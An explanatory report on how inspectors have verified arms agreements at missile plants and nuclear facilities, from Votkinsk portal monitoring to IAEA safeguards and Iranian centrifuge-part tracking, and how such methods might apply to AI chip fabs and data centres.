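# On-site inspection of weapons factories, and whether it could work for AI chip plants and data centres

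## What factory inspection is meant to show

On-site inspection of weapons factories is one way states check that other states are keeping an arms agreement. Inspectors who do not answer to the factory's owner visit the plant, or live beside it for years, and compare what they see with what the owner's government has reported. The United States and the Soviet Union began inspecting each other's missile plants in 1988. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects civilian nuclear plants, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical plants.

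Researchers have more recently proposed similar checks for the plants that make artificial intelligence (AI) chips and for the data centres that run them. No treaty of that kind exists, and the commitments the United States and China have made so far are much looser. In September 2026 they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, though neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Neither commitment sets a number that an inspector could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that verification could allow the two countries to promise each other more,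 since each could be more confident that the other was keeping its word.

### Why an agreement would limit production

If weapons stay where satellites can count them, an agreement can limit the weapons and leave the factories alone. The American-Soviet missile treaties of the 1970s did this by limiting launchers, and each side counted the other's by satellite.

Mobile missiles upset that arrangement. In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-25, an intercontinental missile carried on a road vehicle, and the SS-24, which travelled by rail and carried ten warheads. American analysts worried that satellites might lose count of mobile missiles, and that the Soviet Union might stockpile hidden ones and reload its launchers with them during a war (Congressional Research Service, *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, 2011).

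The plants that built the missiles did not move, and American satellites already watched them to estimate output. But the satellites could not watch a plant at every hour, and at busy plants analysts struggled to tell which vehicles carried missiles. Portal monitoring, which posted inspectors permanently at a plant's exits, replaced the estimate with a count. The Americans kept such a post at Votkinsk, near the Urals. Under the START treaty of 1991, the parties also recorded each mobile missile's serial number as it left the plant and gave notice when it moved between bases. Inspectors could arrive at a base on short notice and check the serial numbers there against the list. This made it risky to keep a hidden missile, because inspectors might find it when it was brought to a declared base for maintenance.

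Two weaknesses of this system also matter for chips. First, as the Congressional Research Service concedes, it would not have stopped a determined Soviet effort to build and hide some missiles, though it made such an effort harder and riskier. Second, a count at the gate misses anything built and moved out before the inspectors arrive, and the United States was unsure how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built by then.

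Arms control also focuses on production where that is the hardest step in making a weapon. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that obtaining weapon-usable uranium or plutonium is harder than designing and assembling a bomb, which is a major reason the IAEA concentrates on the material.

### From declaration to judgement

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge whether the parties are keeping an agreement. This work runs in a cycle, and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a good example. It obliged the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and never to make them again.

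The cycle starts with a declaration, in which each party formally lists its sites, stocks and output. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union declared 130 sites and the United States 31. Inspectors then check the declaration by taking a first inventory, called a baseline inspection. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Treaty Mission*, teams of ten began these inspections 30 days after the two sides exchanged ratifications. They had 60 days to visit the listed bases and support sites, and 24 hours at each to confirm the numbers. Inspectors also watched the destruction of 2,692 missiles over three years, and made a "closeout" visit within 60 days of a notice that a site had ended its missile work.

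Routine visits then checked a sample of sites. Each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Owners have to keep every site in order because they cannot predict which will be inspected next.

When something does not match the record, the parties ask for clarification, usually in a standing commission. Some treaties also allow challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site, declared or not, at another party's request. Leaders must then decide whether ambiguous evidence amounts to a violation and whether the violation matters, a step the Congressional Research Service calls more political than technical. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that success in settling disputes under three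 treaties often depended on politics. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019 after each side accused the other of violations and their commission failed to resolve the matter, as Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*.

The usual American test of verification has been whether inspectors and satellites would reveal a militarily significant violation early enough to respond. No one doing this work expects certainty. Reagan's officials also wanted to catch small violations that mattered only politically, though the two standards looked much alike in testimony to the Senate. What counts as significant depends on the size of the limit. Mayhew and colleagues observe that a ten per cent error matters far less among 4,000 warheads than among 100, and that if the limit is zero, one or two hidden warheads could be decisive. But UNIDIR notes that even patchy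 verification deters cheating, because a cheat cannot know which violations will be discovered.

### Four things an inspector may want to know

An inspector may want to know how much a plant makes, whether it has stopped making something, what a dual-use plant (one that can do both permitted and forbidden work) is being used for, or whether undeclared plants exist. These questions require quite different evidence, though people often group them all under the word "inspection".

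Inspectors can measure a factory's output by counting what it makes, and they can do this from outside the fence if the product is large and distinctive. At a chip plant they would have more to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that inspectors visit plants, use cameras, audit inventories and interview employees to check whether a plant has the capacity it claims and whether it is producing or distributing chips without authorisation.

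A production halt is simpler to check because a single forbidden item proves a violation, so inspectors don't need to keep a running total. It becomes harder to check if the plant keeps making something similar. The Soviet Union intended to keep assembling the permitted SS-25, which had a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20, so the INF negotiators gave the Americans a permanent monitoring presence at the plant instead of a closeout visit.

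At a dual-use plant, an accurate count may not show whether the plant is making weapons. A chemical works can report its tonnage honestly and still be making a nerve agent in one of its reactors. The inspector has to go inside and learn about the process, which puts the owner's trade secrets at risk. Treaties therefore often provide for managed access, which lets the owner cover equipment unrelated to the treaty or answer a question in a less revealing way. Cost is also a problem. UNIDIR judged that continuously monitoring every chemical plant in the world would be extremely expensive, and thought declarations, data analysis and random visits were good enough.

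Even thorough visits to declared plants cannot show that the list of plants is complete. Mayhew and colleagues distinguish between a declaration's correctness (what it contains is true) and its completeness (it leaves nothing out). Until 1991 the IAEA in practice concentrated on declared material at declared sites. The discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme that year exposed the gap, and the agency's members responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave inspectors more information and access to more places.

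### Watching from outside, and two kinds of agreement

States also monitor each other through what the treaties call national technical means, which are satellites, radars, intercepted signals and anything else a state can use without entering the other's territory. A state can use these with or without a treaty, whereas inspectors need the other state's consent. In American-Russian arms control, national technical means provided most of the verification, and inspections under START served to confirm what satellites and declarations had already indicated. Each side also promised in the treaties not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide treaty-limited weapons from them.

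Gerard Smith, who negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences for President Nixon, testified that he would choose national technical means over on-site inspection because inspection could raise ambiguities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* (1988). His preference suited a treaty about large fixed installations, but it would be much harder to defend for a treaty about activity inside buildings.

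Inspections also differ in who is checking whom. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and James McKeon (2026) criticise people who borrow from nuclear history for AI for moving freely between two different practices. The IAEA works within states, checking that a civilian nuclear industry is civilian. Its job is to detect diversion, the secret taking of declared material for weapons, in good time. Arms control works between states that openly possess the weapons and have agreed to limit them. States accept a good deal of intrusion in civilian checks so that inspectors can get a complete picture. Rivals with secrets to protect let inspectors do much less, and each has to accept at home whatever it demands abroad.

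An AI agreement would partly resemble both IAEA safeguards and START. The plants and data centres mostly belong to private companies doing ordinary business, as under IAEA safeguards, but the parties whose compliance matters most would be military rivals, as under START.

### From fab to data centre

Although the worry is about what AI models can do, hardware is easier to check than the models themselves. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, starts from the problem that even developers cannot reliably verify many properties of their own models. The most capable models need huge amounts of computing hardware, large installations are easy to spot, and few companies make the chips. Chips are also physical objects that people can count and withhold, whereas data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost.

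An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run large AI models. A chip plant, or fab, builds many identical processors, layer by layer, on a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. Workers and machines then test the processors, cut the wafer apart and send the working processors for advanced packaging, which joins a processor to stacks of very fast memory to make a finished AI chip. Server makers mount several of these chips on boards inside a server, and an operator installs the servers in a data centre, where cables link thousands of chips so that they can work on one job.

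Only a few companies control the early steps of this path. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging, three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the memory, and one, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. The numbers grow further along the path. The paper cites a count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, whereas the Soviet Union in the 1980s built ballistic missiles by the dozen each year.

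A data centre's workload, the computing job that its chips are running, is usually either training or inference. Training, which often takes weeks, makes or changes a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inference runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The same chips can do both, so a data centre is a dual-use plant in the sense above. This matters because several proposals would allow one and restrict the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would put declared clusters of chips under continuous on-site verification to check that they are not doing large-scale training, and would switch off any chips that could not be adequately checked.

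### The argument for inspecting AI hardware

Like mobile missiles, AI chips are made in a few plants and then dispersed. One can argue from this similarity, and from the record of inspection elsewhere, that inspectors could verify limits on AI chip production and on what particular data centres do. The argument has five premises.

1. Inspectors can count the AI chips that come out of the plants.
2. They can trace those chips and count them where they are installed.
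3. They can tell permitted use from forbidden use.
4. Undeclared capacity stays small, or somebody finds it in time.
5. States will admit inspectors and act on what they find.

Different agreements depend on different premises. A cap on chip output would not need the third, since the chips' purpose would not matter. A ban on large training runs could work with a rough production count if the checks inside data centres were good, but it would fail if a big enough data centre were missing from the list. "In time", in the fourth premise, therefore means before hidden chips can finish whatever the agreement forbids, and "small" means too few to do it at all. Both depend on how much computing the forbidden activity needs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says that, for rules on inference, checks on how models are used would give high confidence only if virtually all the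 relevant clusters were monitored, because inference takes relatively few chips.

Taken together, the first two premises imply that inspectors should find the chips declared at the start, plus those made since, minus those scrapped or lawfully sent elsewhere. If they count fewer, some have gone missing. But if a state leaves 50,000 chips out of its opening declaration, the count will still match the records every year. This is the pre-START missile problem again, and only the fourth premise covers it.

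Koopmanschap and Barten similarly divide the task into preventing forbidden uses of watched chips, bringing every new chip under watch, and finding hidden chips. They set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, which are roughly the starting point of the fifth premise. They also point out that if every new chip goes from the fab into a watched data centre, the search for hidden chips is needed only when the agreement starts, to find those that already exist.

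*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection of fabs, data centres and chip stores as possible today, but lists the labour required and the gaps between visits as drawbacks. The missile treaties closed those gaps by stationing inspectors permanently at the factory gate, which took up to 30 resident inspectors for a single plant under the INF Treaty.

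## Counting missiles at the factory gate

The INF Treaty let each side watch one of the other's missile plants around the clock. American inspectors went to the closed city of Votkinsk, where a plant had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the permitted SS-25. Soviet inspectors went to Magna, Utah, where the Hercules company had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II until June 1987. The United States was not assembling anything that looked like a banned missile, and it opened Magna for reciprocity, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

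The first teams arrived on 2 July 1988. Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at its post for up to 13 years. They could patrol the fence and check what came out at any hour, but they could not enter the plant. Both posts would close early if, after the second year, the Soviet Union went 12 months without assembling any missile that resembled a banned one.

### Checks at the gate

Neither country had opened an arms factory to this kind of inspection before, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Preparations for INF Portal Monitoring Inspections*, and the negotiators set out the procedure in great detail. The treaty's inspection protocol, which the Federation reproduces, allowed each plant one main portal and at most two other exits, which the inspecting side could fit with sensors. Aircraft could not land inside the fence except in an emergency. At Votkinsk, the American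 compound stood 50 yards from the main exit, beside the road and the railway line, and inspectors patrolled a perimeter of 4.7 kilometres, according to the Federation's *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*.

What happened to a vehicle leaving by the main portal depended on its size and on what Soviet officials declared it to hold:

- If it was too small or too light to carry an SS-20 or the missile's longest stage, inspectors let it go.
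- If it was large and heavy enough, but officials had declared that it held no missile, inspectors looked inside. When they found a container or covered object big enough to hide a missile, the Soviet side had to show that it did not.
- If officials had declared a missile, inspectors weighed and measured its canister and could take an X-ray image of the contents. Eight times a year they could also look inside an opened canister and measure the missile's stages.

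Within three days of the end of each month, the team leader gave the hosts a report in English and Russian. It listed the number of vehicles that had carried missiles out and the measurements the inspectors had taken. The hosts could add comments, and both sides signed it.

The size rule kept the work manageable. At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week, according to the official American history of the inspections, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Soviet inspectors watched all departing traffic but needed to measure only cargo that might match the first stage of a Pershing II, which was 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres across. For the first year they did this with a measuring tape and a fixed rod. Hercules was still making other rocket motors in the same complex, so the Americans had to separate the former Pershing plant from the rest with a double fence.

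### Telling two missiles apart

Declared missiles were the hardest to check. An SS-25 left Votkinsk in a closed canister inside a railcar, both much like those used for the SS-20. The SS-25 had three stages to the SS-20's two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long rather than 2.87. Inspectors therefore had to detect a 20-centimetre difference in the middle of a missile that, under the protocol, had to stay in its canister.

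In *The INF Treaty*, a 1988 talk, Roland Lajoie described the American fear that Votkinsk might go on assembling SS-20s and hide them inside sleeves made to look like SS-25s. Lajoie ran the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the United States had set up to carry out the treaty. He admitted that cheating at the one Soviet plant with 30 Americans living outside "may not be the most likely cheating scenario", but he wanted to be able to rule it out.

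The Americans relied mainly on CargoScan, an X-ray machine big enough for a railcar. A cable pulled the car through the machine, and operators measured the length and diameter of the missile's second stage. The inspectors also chose eight canisters a year to open, which made cheating risky but proved nothing about the missiles in unopened canisters. Even with a canister open, they found it hard to see past the third stage, so Lajoie's agency was negotiating for an optical instrument that could reach in and measure the second stage.

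CargoScan was very late. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet officials had to approve its technical documents and Soviet engineers had to put up its building. The Americans then had to ship and test it and get its operating procedures approved. They installed the X-ray source in January 1990, 18 months after the first inspectors arrived. The US government did not consider its monitoring at Votkinsk fully operational until the system was working. Officials told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that the United States had sometimes engaged in technological "overkill", though they thought the equipment might be needed for a later treaty on long-range missiles.

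Monitoring a factory gate also required housing, equipment and support staff. At Votkinsk, five American officers supervised the post and dealt with the plant. Most of the others worked for a contractor, Hughes Technical Services, which sent 23 people, including engineers, linguists, medical staff and cooks. The Americans worked 12-hour shifts in a small metal building, watching the traffic, and had to ask a day ahead for permission to leave their two and a half acres. In January 1989 the US Air Force flew in ten planeloads of furnishings and equipment. Each side paid for its own inspectors' housing, and the Soviet housing in Utah cost $1.6 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The host country also had to provide escorts. At Magna, Lajoie had about one American escort for every Soviet inspector.

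### The railcar of March 1990

In February 1990 the Americans declared CargoScan ready and said that every missile leaving the plant must now go through it, but the Soviets disagreed. Justin Lifflander, an inspector at the site, recalled in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that the Soviets were worried about what the X-rays might do to the missile's solid fuel and what details of its design they might reveal. The official history, on pages hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists Soviet objections about magnetic tape storage, joint operating procedures and X-ray safety. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, answered each of these objections but did not persuade the Soviets.

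On 1 March a railcar with a missile inside came out of the gate. Inspectors measured it by hand, and Peterson asked for a scan, but the Soviets refused to move it to the scanner. Both sides agreed to keep the railcar under constant watch in a building in the American compound while their governments discussed the problem. It stayed there for eight days. Two *Washington Post* columnists wrote that Soviet guards had drawn pistols on the Americans. Lifflander denies this. He says the guards had rifles, never pointed them at anyone, and put them on the floor while people threw a toy football around. The plant's managers were worried about the fines the Soviet Defence Ministry was charging them for late delivery. They told the Americans that the fines had reached $27,000 and asked, half-jokingly, whether they would help pay them.

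On the evening of 9 March, plant officials announced that the railcar was leaving and that others would follow without scans. Peterson protested that this denied the United States its treaty rights, and asked them to open the canister, which they did. The inspectors shone flashlights along the missile and saw three stages, so it appeared to be a permitted SS-25. The railcar then left without a scan, as did two more missiles the same day after inspection by hand.

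Lifflander presents this as a story about cooperation and mentions only the first railcar. The official history calls the Soviet action "extremely serious" and records that Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. The other two railcars matter for judging the method because the official history mentions only a manual inspection of them, and measuring a canister from outside could not show which missile was in it.

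Experts sent by the two governments spent five days at Votkinsk going through the procedures. They agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns and still let CargoScan do what the treaty allowed. By the end of March the Americans were scanning missiles routinely. Lifflander says Washington classed the episode as an "ambiguity" and not a violation.

Another dispute arose after the Soviet Union had broken up. On 25 December 1993, Russia sent what it declared to be a training model of a new silo-based missile out of Votkinsk, and refused to let the inspectors use all their usual procedures on it. According to *From the Archive* (2026), the United States concluded that exits of this kind broke several provisions of the treaty. Both disputes concerned how closely inspectors could examine an object that the plant had already declared. The Americans could at least see that they were being refused,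 and for which object.

### From INF to START and New START

START, which took effect in December 1994, limited long-range missiles instead of banning them, so monitors had to keep a count. The U.S. State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* gave them the right to confirm the number and type of missiles the plant declared, and that no others left. Escorts had to declare any covered object or vehicle big enough to hold a missile, at least 30 minutes before it reached the gate.

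START did not allow X-ray imaging. Monitors still measured and looked at each canister, and noted the serial number, or unique identifier, of every SS-25 and every SS-27, its successor. But they learned less about the inside of each missile than they had with CargoScan.

The two treaties allowed five monitoring posts at four plants. The dates come mainly from a 2007 Defense Threat Reduction Agency fact sheet, *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*.

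| Plant | Treaty | Missile that justified the post | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votkinsk, Russia | INF | SS-20 | July 1988 to May 2001 |
| Magna, Utah | INF | Pershing II | July 1988 to May 2001 |
| Votkinsk, Russia | START | SS-25, later also SS-27 | January 1995 to December 2009 |
| Pavlograd, Ukraine | START | SS-24 | January to May 1995 |
| Promontory, Utah | START | Peacekeeper | Russian right lapsed in April 2001 |

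The Americans kept up to 30 monitors at Votkinsk under START as well, on rotations of 3, 6 or 18 weeks. The wider cost is less certain. Before START was signed, the Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) estimated that compliance and on-site inspection would cost the United States between $410 million and $1.83 billion initially and $100 million to $390 million a year after that, in 1990 dollars. These figures cover the destruction of weapons and every kind of inspection, but the office named continuous monitoring of factories as one of two reasons START would cost more than the other treaties it examined. It also expected START and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe to save at least $9 billion a year in defence spending, so cost alone was a weak argument against stationing inspectors at factories.

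The monitoring stopped being reciprocal after 2001. The Russians no longer had a post in the United States, which had stopped producing new long-range missiles, while Americans still lived outside Russia's main missile plant at Votkinsk. Brookings' *The End of START* (2009), published during the talks on a new treaty, reported that Russia wanted the Americans gone. American accounts conflict on how the monitoring came to end. The Washington Times (2009) reported that Obama administration officials told Congress they "got stuck" with a deal from the Bush years. Paula DeSutter, who had been in charge of verification under Bush, replied that there was only a proposal, which left out Votkinsk because the Bush administration did not intend to limit the number of missiles. The Obama administration did intend to, so in DeSutter's view it had good reason to keep the monitors. AFP's *US, Russia uphold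 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009) cites reports that Washington had pressed for an extension and Moscow had refused. The last 20 American inspectors left on 4 December 2009, the day before START expired.

The next treaty, New START, replaced the monitoring post at the factory gate with notices from Russia. Russia had to tell the United States 48 hours before a new solid-fuelled missile left Votkinsk, and again when it arrived at its destination, so that satellites could follow it, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Each missile still had a unique identifier, and inspectors still visited bases. But the United States relied on Russia to send the notices. If Russia had moved a missile out without one, the Americans would have detected it only if a satellite had taken an image at the right moment, or if they had later found a missile whose identifier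 was not on the list.

By January 2023 Russia was refusing inspections at bases too, and in February it suspended its participation in New START, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. New START was the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It expired in February 2026, so neither country now has a treaty right to inspect the other's missile plants or bases.

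No replacement is close. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the main limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, and there are still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

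### What a gate post leaves out

Gate monitoring suited missiles for reasons that do not hold for most products. A missile stage several metres long has to leave by road or rail, so inspectors could ignore anything smaller, and there were few exits to watch. Output was also low enough for people to examine every item. The Washington Times reported that Russia built dozens of missiles during the 15 years of START monitoring. A finished AI chip fits in a hand, so gate checks at chip packaging plants would have to work differently.

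The method also depended on watching the right plant. Votkinsk only assembled missiles. Other factories sent it the rocket motors and canisters, as Lajoie explained, and the Americans had no permanent post at those factories' gates. If the Soviet Union had opened a second assembly line elsewhere, the same suppliers could have served it, and the inspectors at Votkinsk would have counted that plant's missiles accurately but missed those from the second line.

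Aware of this gap, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment in 1989 how many "anytime, anywhere" inspections it might take to settle worries about hidden stocks or plants. *Verification Technologies* (1990), the unclassified summary of the office's response, also described a way to stockpile missiles openly. The draft START treaty would probably not limit the production and storage of missile types based in fixed silos, so either side could legally stockpile them and deploy them after leaving the treaty. A post at the factory gate could not have prevented this, because the missiles would have been legal when they left the plant.

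The Russian 9M729 cruise missile is the clearest example of what inspectors at a factory gate miss. In July 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a ground-launched missile with a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, which the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it. After the United States published the missile's name in 2017, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the permitted limit.

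The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account of how Russia got round the ban. The treaty allowed longer-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and then tested it from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Each test could pass as legal, but by combining them Russia developed a mobile, ground-launched missile of the banned range.

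According to US intelligence, Russia probably began developing the 9M729 missile by the mid-2000s. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *INF Treaty* records that INF inspections had ended on 31 May 2001, though satellite monitoring continued. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START until 2009, but they were there to count intercontinental missiles. They were also in the wrong place to see the 9M729, which came from a different maker, Novator, whose name The Moscow Times (2018) links to the missile.

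Continuing the INF inspections might not have helped much. Lajoie had stressed that inspectors could go only to sites listed in the treaty and look only for the systems it covered. They might have come across the new launchers if Russia had based them at a listed site, but they would have had no right to search Novator's workshops on suspicion.

Access to the missile would not necessarily have settled the argument either. At Votkinsk in 1990 the inspectors opened a canister and counted the stages, which was enough to tell an SS-25 from an SS-20, but the dispute over the 9M729 was about its range. Russia said the missile was longer than a permitted one because it had a larger warhead and guidance system, and that it had flown less than 480 kilometres in a test at its maximum range. In January 2019 Russia showed foreign observers a launcher and a missile container. American officials stayed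 away, arguing that a static display would not answer questions about range. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, it was unclear whether the launcher or the container held a 9M729.

The United States detected the missile through its own intelligence. It had noticed worrying activity as early as 2008 and began raising it with Russia in 2013, about three years before Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. The treaty's commission discussed the missile in November 2016 and December 2017 without resolving the dispute. At the last talks, in January 2019, Russia offered to display the missile in exchange for an American demonstration that launchers in Romania could not fire banned missiles. The United States rejected the offer and insisted that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. The treaty lapsed that August.

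## Keeping account of nuclear material and centrifuge parts

The Americans at Votkinsk counted whole missiles from outside a fence, whereas IAEA inspectors go inside the plant. Much of the material they must account for is gas, powder or liquid, which an operator could remove a little at a time. Their main task at a declared plant is to detect diversion, so they compare the operator's books with what they can count, weigh and sample themselves.

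The agency calls this system of checks safeguards, and runs it with a fairly small field force. The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites. Massimo Aparo, its head of safeguards, said in Nuclear Engineering International that its inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at such sites in 2023. That is about 11 days per site, or 38 inspectors in the field on an average day. A single difficult country can require much more work. According to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), 122 inspectors were eligible to work in Iran. The extra monitoring under the 2015 nuclear agreement and Iran's additional protocol cost an estimated €10.4 million a year, of which €4.6 million came from outside the agency's regular budget.

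### How inspectors check a plant

The checks begin with design verification. The state describes the plant's layout, equipment and flow of material in a questionnaire, and inspectors review the answers and then visit to see whether the plant matches them. They learn where to measure, and where someone could take material out unseen. Under the IAEA's original rule, a state normally had to send the design at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A stricter version requires it as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying the stricter version in February 2021. Among states with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, it is the only one not applying that version, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

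Next come the books. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the physical inventory listing, in which the operator itemises all the nuclear material in the plant by type, quantity, form and location. Inspectors check the listing against the material itself, normally once a year, and work out a material balance for the period since the last check:

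material unaccounted for = opening stock + material in − material out − closing stock

The difference between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material should be zero in a store of sealed containers. It is rarely zero in a plant that processes gas or powder, because every measurement has some error and some material stays in the pipes. At Iran's enrichment plants after February 2021, for example, the International Atomic Energy Agency could verify enriched uranium only after operators had removed it from the centrifuges, so it had to estimate how much was still inside.

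Chips are more like the sealed containers, since an inspector can count them exactly. Krawec suggests that data centre operators could file a similar inventory of chips, servers, memory and networking equipment, but thinks this would be hard for now because no international body has the power to demand one.

Inspectors rely on seals and cameras to cover the time between visits. If a seal on a container is intact, they do not have to measure the contents again, and camera footage shows whether anyone has moved equipment or opened a store. Together with the visits, this gives the agency continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared items are. At some plants the agency also installs instruments that take measurements continuously, such as a monitor that reads how far a plant is enriching its uranium. (Enriching means raising the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains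 a chain reaction. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to a few per cent, and weapons-grade uranium is about 90 per cent.)

Inspectors can use samples to check what an operator says about its process. In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to as much as 60 per cent and told the agency that the level was fluctuating. Environmental samples that inspectors took that month contained uranium enriched to as much as 63 per cent, which supported Iran's account.

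Analysts in Vienna then compare the state's reports and the inspectors' findings with outside information, such as trade data, scientific papers and news. Krawec attributes much of the system's strength to this cross-checking. The agency also has the right to go beyond routine inspection, through complementary access and special inspections, mainly to look for undeclared activity.

### How much, how soon and how many

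Inspectors cannot measure everything all the time, so the IAEA sets goals for how much missing material they should be able to detect, and how quickly. The amount is called a "significant quantity", which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 per cent or more). For less enriched uranium it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235, because a state would have to enrich the material further before using it in a bomb.

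The time limit is called the "detection time". According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency bases it on how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into bomb components, cautiously assuming that the state has already built and tested everything else. Inspectors should therefore verify fresh highly enriched uranium every month, but normally need to verify low-enriched uranium only once a year.

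For example, the agency estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or 10.6 significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026).

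Bookkeeping is not enough in a large processing plant. If a plant handled 5,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements were off by 1 per cent, the error would be 50 kilograms, or about six significant quantities. Cameras and seals help because they can reveal that someone has removed material even when the loss is too small to show up in the accounts.

If the material comes in separate items, inspectors can check a random sample. The number of checks they need is approximately

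n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/k))

where N is the number of declared items, k is the number that the operator has falsified, and β is the chance of missing all of them that the inspectors are willing to accept. The reasoning is short. If inspectors check a fraction n/N of the items, they miss any one falsified item with probability 1 − n/N. They miss all k with probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the rule.

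Suppose a store holds 1,000 containers of highly enriched uranium, each with 2.5 kilograms of uranium-235. A state would have to empty ten of them to get a significant quantity, so k is 10. If the inspectors accept a 5 per cent chance of missing all ten, they need to check about 259 containers. The answer depends heavily on k:

| Falsified items among 1,000 | Checks needed for a 5% chance of missing them all |
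|---|---|
| 1 | 950 |
| 10 | 259 |
| 100 | 30 |

Checking a small share of the items is therefore likely to catch a cheat who must falsify many of them to gain anything, but unlikely to catch one who needs to falsify only a single item. The same calculation would apply to AI chips, with k set by how many chips a forbidden project would need.

The rule assumes that inspectors choose the items at random and that each check would expose a falsified one. Like any check of declared items, it can detect diversion from the declared stock but not material that was never declared.

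### Monitoring centrifuge parts in Iran

Under ordinary safeguards, inspectors track nuclear material but do not normally count the machines that process it. Under the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, they also monitored the workshops that made Iran's centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. This monitoring is the closest precedent for inspecting a factory that makes AI hardware, because inspectors had to keep track of small manufactured parts that contained no nuclear material.

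The monitoring concentrated on rotor tubes and bellows. A rotor tube is a thin-walled cylinder that spins inside the centrifuge, and a bellows is a flexible joint that connects sections of the rotor in some designs. Every centrifuge needs a rotor, so inspectors who know how many rotors a country has made and where they are can estimate how many centrifuges it could be running in a secret plant.

From January 2016 the agency kept this account in several ways:

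- Iran declared how many rotor tubes, bellows and assembled rotors it had made and how many it held, and inspectors could check the items.
- The agency kept a continuous watch, with seals and cameras among other means, on the places and equipment that Iran used to make rotor tubes and bellows.
- It checked the carbon fibre that Iran used for some of the rotors, since the agreement set specifications for it.
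- Cameras recorded the mechanical testing of centrifuges. Others watched the centrifuges that Iran had put into storage, to confirm that it took them out only to replace broken ones.

With inspectors also visiting the enrichment plants, the agency could follow a rotor from the workshop to the machine it ended up in.

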